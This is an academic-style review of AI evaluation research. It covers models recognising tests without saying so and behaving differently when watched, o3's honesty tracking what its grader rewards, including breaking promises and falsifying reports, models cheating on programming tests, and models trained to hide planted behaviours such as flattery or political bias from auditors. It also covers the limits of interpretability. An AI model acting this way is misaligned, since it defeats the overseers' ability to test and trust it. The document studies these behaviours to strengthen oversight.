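Evaluators have measured commercial models' awareness of being tested by asking them afterwards whether an interaction was a test, and by counting how often they mention the possibility unprompted. These measures can move in opposite directions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used both on Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. When asked, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

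Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, take these figures from Anthropic's (2026) safety report on Opus 4.6. They point out that a model may mention tests less often either because it recognises fewer of them or because it no longer remarks on them. The rise to 45.5% makes the first explanation unlikely here. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* (2026), a commentary, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model can often distinguish tests from real use even when it does not say so. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply.

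Asking a model whether it was being tested gives it the idea, so its answer doesn't show whether it had thought of this while it was working. The share of tests that a model identifies also means little unless evaluators know how often it mistakes real conversations for tests.

Several studies found that models rarely mention being tested unless prompted. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers from each of six open models to prompts from an honesty benchmark, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The models' activations still distinguished test prompts from real ones to some extent. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also describes the rate of visible mentions in its tests as extremely low. However, Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one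 leading model's alignment because the model referred to being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

A model could recognise every test and still behave as it does in use. Donnelly and colleagues review evidence on whether recognition affects behaviour. In some studies, models that mentioned being tested tended to behave more safely. But an alarming scenario might cause both the remark and the caution, so experiments that change the model's awareness are more informative. In one such experiment, adding or removing remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning changed how often it took covert actions.

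*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites an experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from mentioning tests. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

Donnelly and colleagues cite 2026 work by Amelie Knecht and colleagues, who inserted or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that how models' written reasoning reflects hints about someone's preferred answer depends on whether the hint comes from the user or from a tool. Leaving out the cases where a model mentioned being tested did not explain the difference. These findings concern what models write about tests, and a model may still recognise a test after its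 remark has been deleted.

Nayan and colleagues gave one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 2,587 pairs of requests that differed only in whether they presented the situation as real or hypothetical. The model refused outright 16.5% of the time in the real version and 10.7% in the hypothetical one. Ambiguous answers rose by most of that difference, and the rate of clear compliance hardly changed.

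They also gave 35 models a set of harmful requests with several framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. This fell to 13.2% when the prompt announced that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real. Both framings apparently made the models more cautious, so the lower rate under a grader is weak evidence that models behave better because they are being tested.

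Compliance changed significantly in 21 of 140 comparisons between a reframed request and the original. The measures of how well a model detected tests, how much its behaviour changed and how easily researchers could control its awareness were mostly unrelated, with only one of 15 correlations between them significant. An evaluator therefore can't use a single awareness score to decide how far to discount a model's safety results.

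### Making tests more realistic

Behavioural evaluators can try to remove the clues that a scenario is a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute did this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which examined whether models would sabotage safety research. The models played a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to do the work badly on purpose. The study used Petri, an open-source tool in which another model plays the users and produces the results of the assistant's actions. Petri's scenarios were often unconvincing, so the researchers rebuilt them to imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, as closely as they could.

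To measure realism, they took records of their own staff's work with Claude Code, summarised the tasks and had the simulation run them. They then showed three Claude models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was more likely to be a test. Most did worse than chance, and the best, an early version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

All three models, however, rated the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than real work. Their reasoning often mentioned that the situations were unusually sensitive and the stakes high. Souly and colleagues distinguish awareness that comes from an unrealistic environment, such as a tool that returns implausible results, from awareness that comes from the task itself. They had largely removed the first source for ordinary work, but the second may be unavoidable because models rarely work in the situations that worry evaluators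 most.

They argue that a test is still valid when the task itself makes the model suspect it is being tested, as long as the same tasks come up in real use, because the model would be equally suspicious there. This is a good reply for ordinary programming tasks, but it is less convincing for opportunities to sabotage safety research, which a model may encounter in tests long before it encounters them in real use.

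The researchers found no sabotage. An automatic grader flagged a few transcripts, but people reviewed a sample of these and judged them all false alarms. Across the scenarios, the early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not see its reasoning. They acknowledge that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

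### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Another approach leaves the clues in place and tries to make a hidden aim show up in behaviour anyway. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes a model that does what its developers want from a reward-seeker, which does whatever it thinks will score well with the automatic grader used in reinforcement learning. The two behave identically if the grader rewards what the developers want, so the paper measures reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

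Telling the model what the grader wants would not work well, because the model might recognise the statement as a test. When the researchers tried it, one model sided with users on the grounds that graders would reward this. They therefore trained the belief into the model with thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents described what the grader and others preferred but never how AI models behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

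Early attempts failed because changing a model's beliefs about one party also changed its beliefs about the others. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read documents claiming that European law favoured a certain style of code, inferred that the leadership must want that style too, and adopted it. The researchers solved this by making the preferences conflict. They trained one copy of a model to believe that the grader wanted single quotation marks in code and the leadership wanted double ones, and another copy to believe the opposite.

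The measure is *R*₁ − *R*₂, where *R*₁ is the share of the first copy's programs that use single quotes and *R*₂ is the second copy's share. If the first copy uses single quotes 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in favour of the grader. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of about zero. The published averages use a logarithmic version of this measure, which still registers changes when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

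Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it still worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, and they think their training did not fully overcome this.

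They then applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. The documents stated either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

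| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

In the first condition, the late version broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents. It mostly kept its promise when it believed that the grader valued honesty, even though the leadership now wanted the task finished. Its honesty therefore depended largely on what it thought would score well. The same pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports. On 14 sets of programming tasks, the late version also followed the grader's preferences about code style more than the early version did, but its behaviour changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

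Redwood Research supplied a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on programming tests, which served as a further check. This version's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

This is the strongest reply from the behavioural side to the problem of evaluation awareness. The researchers used only the models' outputs to separate two hypotheses that ordinary tests could not have separated. But they had to train the models to do it, so the method is not strictly behavioural evaluation. They also assume that the training changed only the beliefs they meant to change. Bakman and colleagues showed that a harmless update can make a model behave very differently, so the edited copy may not be a reliable guide to the original.

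The evidence about o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The models sometimes failed to use the implanted beliefs, so finding no gap may mean only that the method did not work. A more capable model might also notice that someone had altered its beliefs and hide its preferences. The method compares only the parties that the researchers name in the documents, so it would not reveal whether a model gave most weight to something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models.

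## Whether an explanation of the internals is the only one that fits

Behavioural test results are often consistent with several hypotheses about a model, and people who want internal evidence in evaluations expect it to narrow the choice. It can do so only if the weights and activations fit one explanation better than its rivals. Researchers have checked this most thoroughly in networks small enough that they could go through the candidate explanations one by one.

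### Thousands of explanations for one logic gate

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their example network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They looked for explanations of it in two ways that match the two main strategies in research on large models.

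One strategy starts by finding circuits. The researchers ran every possible part of the network with everything else removed, and kept the parts that always gave the right answer. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A reading was valid if each neuron's activation matched its gate's output for the neurons feeding into it.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm, such as "at least one input is 1, and they are not both 1", and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate results. To check a match, the researchers patched the activations of the chosen neurons from one input into another and compared the output with what the algorithm would give after the same swap. A match was perfect if the two outputs agreed for every pair of inputs.

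| Question | Answer for the example network |
|---|---|
| How many circuits reproduce the behaviour exactly? | 85 |
| How many valid readings does one circuit have? | 536 on average, 45,543 in total |
| How many algorithms match the computation perfectly? | Both of the two they tried |
| In how many places do these algorithms fit? | 159 for the two together |

In another network of the same size, they tried all 56 formulas for XOR with up to three layers of gates. Four matched perfectly, each in two or four different places.

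As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm strategy. No network had only one interpretation of its circuits, and fewer than 2% had only one match between an algorithm and a set of neurons. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, 3,209 circuits reproduced the work of the last few layers.

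These counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit, which differ for two reasons. One is the choice of where to divide activations labelled 0 from those labelled 1. For example, one neuron has a high activation when both inputs are 0, a middling one when only one input is 1, and a low one when both are 1. A researcher who has only two labels can draw the line in either gap, so the neuron means either "neither input is 1" or "at most one input is 1". With three labels, the researcher could say that the neuron counts the ones, and the two readings would no longer compete.

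The other source of ambiguity is combinations of activations that never occur. Suppose neuron X is 1 when at most one of two inputs is 1, and neuron Y is 1 when both are 0. A later neuron that reads X and Y may fit both the gate "X or Y" and "X" alone. The two differ only when X is 0 and Y is 1, and no input can produce that state because both inputs would have to be 1 and also 0. A researcher could still force the activations into that state to see which gate is right.

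The variety of circuits is harder to explain away, since the 85 circuits use different neurons and connections.

### Rival circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found different circuits that perform the same task in the language model GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The researchers searched for a set of connections that could do this with all the others switched off, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two sets contained 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, but the model chose the right name every time with either set. After 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every set.

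Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has no privileged mechanism for the task. Some of their figures suggest that this is too sweeping, because the two sets of connections depend heavily on the 11 they share. Those 11 alone could do the task with over 90% accuracy. When the researchers removed the first set from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between the two names would give, even though 1,193 of the second set's connections remained.

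Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a task in which models copy a word from earlier in a sequence. They extracted 75 circuits from five models with up to 1.4 billion weights, finding some circuits with rare words and others with common words. In the largest model, even two searches with equally common words produced circuits that shared less than 40% of their combined connections. But circuits found with one group of words mostly worked on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most groups shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When the researchers swapped activations between rare and common words, the computation still worked. They concluded that the search method was picking different samples from one set of interchangeable circuits.

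Individual neurons can be interchangeable too. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three small models who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the main character is Simba. Copying in the activations that 12 chosen neurons had on a simpler question, which asked only for the main character, made the models prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, for this and other questions of this kind. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so alone. This was more common when the model had low confidence in its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for low confidence after seeing some of the results.

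### How a claim about structure yields a prediction

Evaluators need to know whether rival explanations predict different things, and a claim about structure predicts very little by itself. Consider the claim that a certain part of an adding network adds the carried 1. To predict that the network will answer 4,782 to 3,274 + 1,518 with that part switched off, a researcher also has to assume that the method of switching it off does no other damage and that no other part takes over:

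(claim ∧ no other damage ∧ no takeover) → 4,782

If the network answers 4,792, at least one of the three assumptions is false, but the result does not show which.

Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but in 1850 Léon Foucault showed that it travels more slowly. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that this experiment refuted the assumptions behind the prediction only as a group. A physicist could in principle keep the particle theory and change the assumptions about how water acts on the particles.

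Yavuz's other experiment shows how much an explanation can depend on the assumption about damage. Twelve neurons in a small model seemed to help it answer questions about capital cities. Setting their activations to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the twelve neurons' activations with their values from other questions also had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same activations whatever the question, so setting them to zero had removed a constant that the rest of the network relied on. The first result alone would have suggested that they held information about the particular city.

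Researchers also often read features from a replacement network, such as a sparse autoencoder, and assume that it computes what the model computes. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this assumption by rewording sentences. In one example, a sentence about cultivating a pathogen activated features related to disease, but after a small change of wording, the strongest features related to workplace culture. An auditor who relied on the features would have blocked the first request and allowed the second. The replacement network may not be at fault, because the underlying model's own next-word prediction changed for 21% of the sentences in which they replaced one word with a synonym.

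Few researchers state such assumptions. In a position paper, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims.

### Provisos

Duhem's argument allows that a large enough set of hypotheses could imply a definite observation. Hempel (1988), in *Provisoes*, argued that in general even this is not so. Suppose iron filings cling to a metal bar. A physicist infers that the bar is a magnet, that breaking it would give two magnets, and that the halves, hung close together on threads, would swing into a straight line. The theory of magnetism does not guarantee this, because a draught or another strong magnet nearby could spoil the result. If *S*₁ describes the situation, *T* is the theory and *S*₂ is the prediction, the inference is

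(*P* ∧ *S*₁ ∧ *T*) → *S*₂

where *P* is a proviso that nothing else present affects the outcome. No theory contains a list of everything that might interfere. Newton's theory of gravitation, for instance, neither asserts nor denies that other forces exist.

The proviso usually cannot be stated in observational terms either. For example, saying that no other magnetic field is present requires the theoretical term "magnetic field". This weakens the case for doing without theoretical terms, because the replacement theories that Craig's theorem provides preserve only the observational predictions that the original theory implies without such provisos.

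Predictions based on circuits also hold only under certain conditions. In GPT-2, Chen and colleagues found a path of three connections from input to output that could choose the right name 86.7% of the time on its own. Cutting any one of the three left the model's accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. Predicting that one cut would make the model fail therefore requires assuming that no other component compensates. That assumption is about activations, which a list of prompts and answers does not include. More generally, Barez and colleagues write that researchers who find one computation that contributes to a behaviour often cannot tell whether it is sufficient or one of several that produce the behaviour together.

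A model is still an easier case than a magnet, because its components form a finite list and a draught cannot disturb it. Its complete weights imply its output for each input, provided that the hardware works, so Hempel's objection does not apply to the complete table of inputs and outputs. It does apply to any explanation that mentions only some of the components, since such an explanation assumes that the others do not interfere. Someone with the weights can check this for one input by recording what all the other components do, but it remains an assumption for inputs that nobody has run.

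Hempel also considered what scientists should do when a prediction fails. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. This worked because they could say what was interfering and look for it. A scientist who blamed unspecified interference for every failure would have a theory that predicted nothing. Similarly, a researcher who removes a component, sees no effect and concludes that a backup took over should be able to find the backup.

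### Theories that agree on every observation

The philosopher W. V. Quine took Duhem's argument further. In *On Empirically Equivalent Systems of the World* (1975), he considered the thesis that any theory of the world has a rival that contradicts it but fits every possible observation equally well. Some of these rivals are spurious. If we swap the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout physics, the new theory says that molecules are parts of electrons, which contradicts the old one, but it makes the same predictions and anyone can translate it back. Quine thought the serious version of the thesis concerned rivals that no translation could reconcile, and he accepted that our own theories probably have some.

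Some of the rivals that Méloux and colleagues found are spurious in this way. Their four matching formulas for XOR form two pairs, and swapping the labels 0 and 1 on certain neurons turns one formula in each pair into the other. For example, "at least one, and not both" becomes "not (both or neither)". Méloux and colleagues excluded such trivial variants when they counted explanations for larger sets of networks, and many explanations remained.

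Other explanations differ only in their level of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on the level of abstraction a researcher chooses, so it cannot be unique. Trivially, every circuit is an interpretation of itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that accounts of a neural network at different levels need not contradict each other, just as an account of a cell's chemistry does not contradict an account of the organ it belongs to. Méloux and colleagues tried to avoid differences in level of detail by comparing only explanations with the same purpose and the same kind of simplification.

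Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin replied to Quine in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991), arguing that nobody can establish once and for all that two theories have the same observable consequences. New instruments change what scientists can observe. Theories also need auxiliary assumptions to yield predictions, and these assumptions change as knowledge grows. Two theories that now agree on every observation may therefore disagree later.

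Interpretability tools can sometimes distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. For example, someone who can only send prompts cannot tell whether a model adds column by column or looks up sums in a stored table, but someone who can patch activations can.

The XOR networks are a less favourable case because the researchers could already read and change every activation, so they would learn nothing more from a better instrument. They can then rule out more explanations only by setting stricter requirements, and there is some evidence that this helps. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues repeatedly searched for circuits that only had to choose the right name, and the least similar pair shared 6% of their combined connections. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the least similar pair shared 34%.

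Laudan and Leplin also argued that evidence can support a hypothesis without being one of its consequences. The theory of continental drift implies both that regions of the earth once had different climates and that old rocks are magnetised in directions that no longer match the earth's field. The rocks' magnetism supports the theory, and through it the claim about climate, even though that claim doesn't imply anything about magnetism. Similarly, evidence from other models could favour one of two explanations that fit a given model equally well. Hu and colleagues cite research in which circuits in models of different sizes followed much the same algorithm using different components. That would be a reason to prefer an explanation that uses the recurring algorithm, though a particular model may be an exception.

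### When rival explanations do no harm

The existence of rival explanations may not matter if they agree on everything people need to predict, a possibility Méloux and colleagues consider. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but give the same predictions, and physicists use both. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues would likewise judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports prediction and intervention, not by whether it is the one true division. The copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied fit this view well, since for most purposes it would not matter which one a researcher had found.

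The reply depends on which predictions the rival explanations agree on. Researchers can check whether two explanations of an XOR network agree on all four of its basic inputs, but a language model has so many possible inputs that they compare rival circuits on only a sample. Suppose one explanation of the faulty adding network includes the part that detects 777,777 and another leaves it out. The two would agree on every sum in nearly any random sample of a thousand, yet disagree about the one fault an evaluator needs to know about. Agreement between explanations therefore has the same weakness as a passed test suite, unless researchers have reason to think the explanations also agree on untested inputs.

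Rival explanations also matter more to someone who wants to prevent a behaviour than to someone who wants to produce it. In 17 of Yavuz's 28 cases, either of two separate groups of neurons could change the model's answer, so a researcher who wanted to change it needed only one. A developer who wants to be sure that a model cannot give dangerous instructions has to find every mechanism that can produce them. If the developer cuts one connection, the model's behaviour may barely change, as happened with GPT-2.

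*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines the problems that the finding by Méloux and colleagues creates when a developer files an explanation with a regulator as evidence. It varies seven choices that analysts make when they extract and score a circuit, and argues that the resulting evidence does not hold up under changes that an analyst could reasonably defend. A developer could then try several defensible analyses and file the most reassuring one.

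A regulator could respond by asking whether different methods agree. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests that this is easier to settle than whether any method has found the true structure. Requiring agreement would make it harder to pick a convenient result, but methods that learn from the same data can miss the same things. If none of that data included a sum beginning with 777,777, every method might give the same account of the adding network and leave out the fault.

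## Whether looking inside finds what behavioural tests miss

An evaluator may not need the one true explanation of a model's internals if a tool for reading them can point to a fault that tests have missed. Researchers have tested such tools in auditing games of the kind Hubinger considered. They plant faults in models and count how often an investigator finds the faults with each tool.

### An auditing game with 56 models

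In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One copy always flatters the user, another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

The researchers used four training methods for each behaviour, producing 56 models. Half of the models learned from 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had behaved that way. At first the models often admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them to conceal it. The milder method used only examples of successful concealment, while the stronger one also penalised admissions.

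The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in 2025. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model judged whether any of the guesses was right. The researchers ran this process 16 times for each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Some of the extra tools also used only inputs and outputs, but they let the agent write the opening words of the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message, or give it plain text to continue, none of which a chat window allows. These tools made no difference by themselves, with success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%. When a second model wrote many varied inputs for the agent and returned all the results, the rates rose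 to 58.0% for continuing text, 53.2% for writing the user's message, and 51.6% for supplying the opening words.

Five other tools used the model's internals. Two of them steered it, one towards honesty and one towards admitting its behaviour. A sparse autoencoder listed the features that were active as the model read a set of general questions. The logit lens converted activations from partway through the network into guesses about the next token, and an activation oracle, a model trained to interpret activations, described them in words. The benefit of these tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

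| How the model learned the behaviour | Training to conceal it | Average effect of the five internal tools | Continuing text, with a second model's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% | 86.6% success |
| Conversations | Milder | Almost none, at about 34% with or without them | Modest gain |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse than chat alone | 82.6% success |
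| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse than chat alone | Little or no gain |

The internal tools behind the 46.9% average varied widely. On those models, steering towards honesty did 11 points worse than chat alone, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. That is better than 40.2% but still far below 86.6%. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of either kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

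In some cases an internal tool made a large difference. One group of models criticised AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. For the model that had learned this from documents and had the milder training, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed active features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent found the behaviour in 14 runs with the activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two assisted black-box tools.

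None of the internal tools helped with the models that were always positive with Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

### Why good tools did not help the investigator

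Before running the full game, the researchers checked whether some tools' output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this check did not always help the agent.

In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could give the model plain text to continue, it never did so. The unassisted agent succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the assisted version found reliably. When the agent could write the opening words of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

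A tool could also distract the agent from a method that was working. In one condition, agents received summaries of conversations between the model and Petri, the automated testing tool. They questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Steering towards honesty caused a similar problem because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have.

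The agent still had difficulty forming the right hypothesis. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected answers to the known tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a good clue, but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code. It also misread behavioural evidence, mistaking another model's growing enthusiasm during a conversation, as described in Petri's summaries, for flattery.

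These results therefore measure a tool together with its user. A person, or a more capable agent than Haiku 4.5, might have recognised the programming clue. The black-box tools also added nothing until a second model wrote the inputs. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the way a tool is presented to matter less as agents improve. The game shows that internal tools gave this agent little help, but this is weaker evidence about how much they could help a better one.

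### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Planting a behaviour gives researchers a known answer to check, but it may also make the behaviour unusually easy to find. *AuditBench* reports that models trained on documents were easy to investigate by giving them text to continue, probably because they had been trained to produce text describing their own behaviour. A model that developed an unwanted behaviour in ordinary training might never have been trained on a description of it.

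Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and colleagues, who found that training a model on a narrow subject changes a small, readable part of its activations. An AI agent that compared the activations before and after such training identified the subject significantly more accurately than agents that could only send prompts. Internal evidence clearly helped here, but the agent needed a copy of the model from before the training. A behaviour that develops gradually over months of varied training may not leave such a concentrated trace.

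*AuditBench* may also have been unfavourable to internal tools. Its planted behaviours showed up readily once the agent raised the right subject, so the agent could confirm them in conversation. Internal evidence should matter most for behaviours that almost no prompt reveals, and *AuditBench* had few if any of these. The stronger concealment training may also have made the models harder to investigate than most natural ones, which are not trained to hide a particular fault.

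Nobody knows which of the four kinds of planted model is most like a future commercial model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures interpretability tools by how much they help a second model make predictions. It likewise notes that results in auditing games vary with how researchers trained the model, and that a tool's advantage may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

Earlier games with human investigators had mixed results. In one that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four teams found a hidden objective that researchers had planted. In another, investigators with only black-box access could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming. The second result shows a limit of behavioural testing, but not that another method would have succeeded.

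### Looking for unspoken awareness of a test

Internal evidence could be especially useful when a model recognises a test without mentioning it, because its outputs may give no sign of this. To check a tool meant to detect such awareness, researchers need to know when the model has recognised a test, so Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to report when it has.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on 164,470 invented documents about a family of AI models that add the section sign, §, to an answer whenever they believe someone is testing them. The model learned to do this, but it also wrote at length about whether it was in a test, so the researchers trained it further on examples with this reasoning removed. The resulting model rarely mentions tests, and a reader who does not know the code would not understand its mark.

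When its instructions identified it as one of the family, the model put the mark in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU exam questions and 14.8% of its answers to real conversations from WildChat. It marked only 5.0% of its answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but 94.3% when the instructions also announced an evaluation. When the instructions denied that there was an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every set the researchers tried. The idea of a test therefore affects how often the model uses the mark, but without an announcement the model mostly marks answers to exam-like questions, not to requests whose purpose looks suspicious.

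The researchers then tried to predict the mark from activations recorded before it appeared. They used ten probes and 22 readings from the Jacobian lens, which uses activations in the middle of a network to estimate which words the model is inclined to produce. If those include many words about evaluation, the model may have recognised a test. They also put the question to an activation oracle. They built all these tools with the original model, so that none contained information about the mark. An auditor of a real model would also lack this information.

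Each tool's score shows how often it ranked a marked case above an unmarked one, and guessing would again give 0.5. The table gives the best version of each tool on four sets of prompts:

| Set of prompts | Best probe | Best lens reading | Best oracle reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| Prompts for studying awareness (EvalAwareBench) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
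| Further prompts of that kind (Triggers) | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

No tool worked on all four sets, and none did better than chance on the last one. Even the higher scores should be read with caution, because the first word of each reasoning puzzle, either "Answer" or "Make", predicts the mark with a score of 0.973, better than any tool in the table. Donnelly and colleagues also chose the best of many versions of each tool by its results on these prompts, so a test on new prompts would probably give lower scores.

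A vector that can control a behaviour may still be useless for detecting it. Steering with one vector raised the share of marked answers on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 0.2%. When used as a probe, the same vector had a median score of 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. Steering experiments like those in the previous sections therefore do not show that a tool can detect when a model has recognised a test on its own.

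The study covers one model, and the model's mark is an imperfect sign that it has recognised a test. On tasks that required tool use, the model seldom produced the mark even when its instructions announced a test. Some apparent errors by the detection tools may therefore be cases where the model recognised a test but left out the mark. Donnelly and colleagues think their setting was easy in several respects, since the model relied on conspicuous cues, but the detection tools still failed.

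### A small model that always answered yes

In another experiment, an internal tool did far better than the model's answers. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a language model with 0.6 billion weights 1,200 problems, each with a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half the conclusions were valid, and the other half contained a single change that made them wrong. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right exactly 50% of the time.

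Villuri and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the model's activations. The questions came from 30 logical structures, and the probe was right 89.8% of the time when tested on a structure left out of its training. An evaluator who saw only the model's answers would have concluded that it could not do the task at all.

The answers discarded information that was still present in the model's output probabilities. As with any next token, the model computes a score *z* for "yes" and another for "no", and its answer depends on the margin between them:

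*m* = *z*ᵧₑₛ − *z*ₙₒ

If *m* is above zero, the model answers "yes". The margin was above zero for all 1,200 questions, but it was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. Suppose it is 3.5 for a valid conclusion and 2.4 for an invalid one. The model answers "yes" to both, but an evaluator who moved the dividing line from zero to about 2.9 would classify both correctly. Villuri and colleagues fitted such a line on 29 of the logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, in turn for each structure. They also tried asking in better ways:

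| What the evaluator relies on | Share of correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| The model's one-word answer | 50.0% |
| The margin, with one fitted dividing line | 81.0% |
| The answer, after four worked examples in the prompt | 81.4% |
| The answer, after the model has reasoned at length | 90.2% |
| The probe on activations | 89.8% |

Anyone can add worked examples or ask the model to reason before it answers, and asking it to reason matched the probe. The fitted line requires token probabilities, which count as behaviour here but are not shown by some commercial services. The worked examples seem to have helped mainly by shifting the margins. They moved the average from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero and mostly kept the questions in the same order.

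The probe's score may overstate how well the model was solving the logic. A probe that saw the activations for the conclusion but not the premises still did much better than chance, because some of the altered conclusions sounded implausible. When the researchers made an invalid conclusion by swapping the roles of the things it mentioned, the probe needed the premises to do well.

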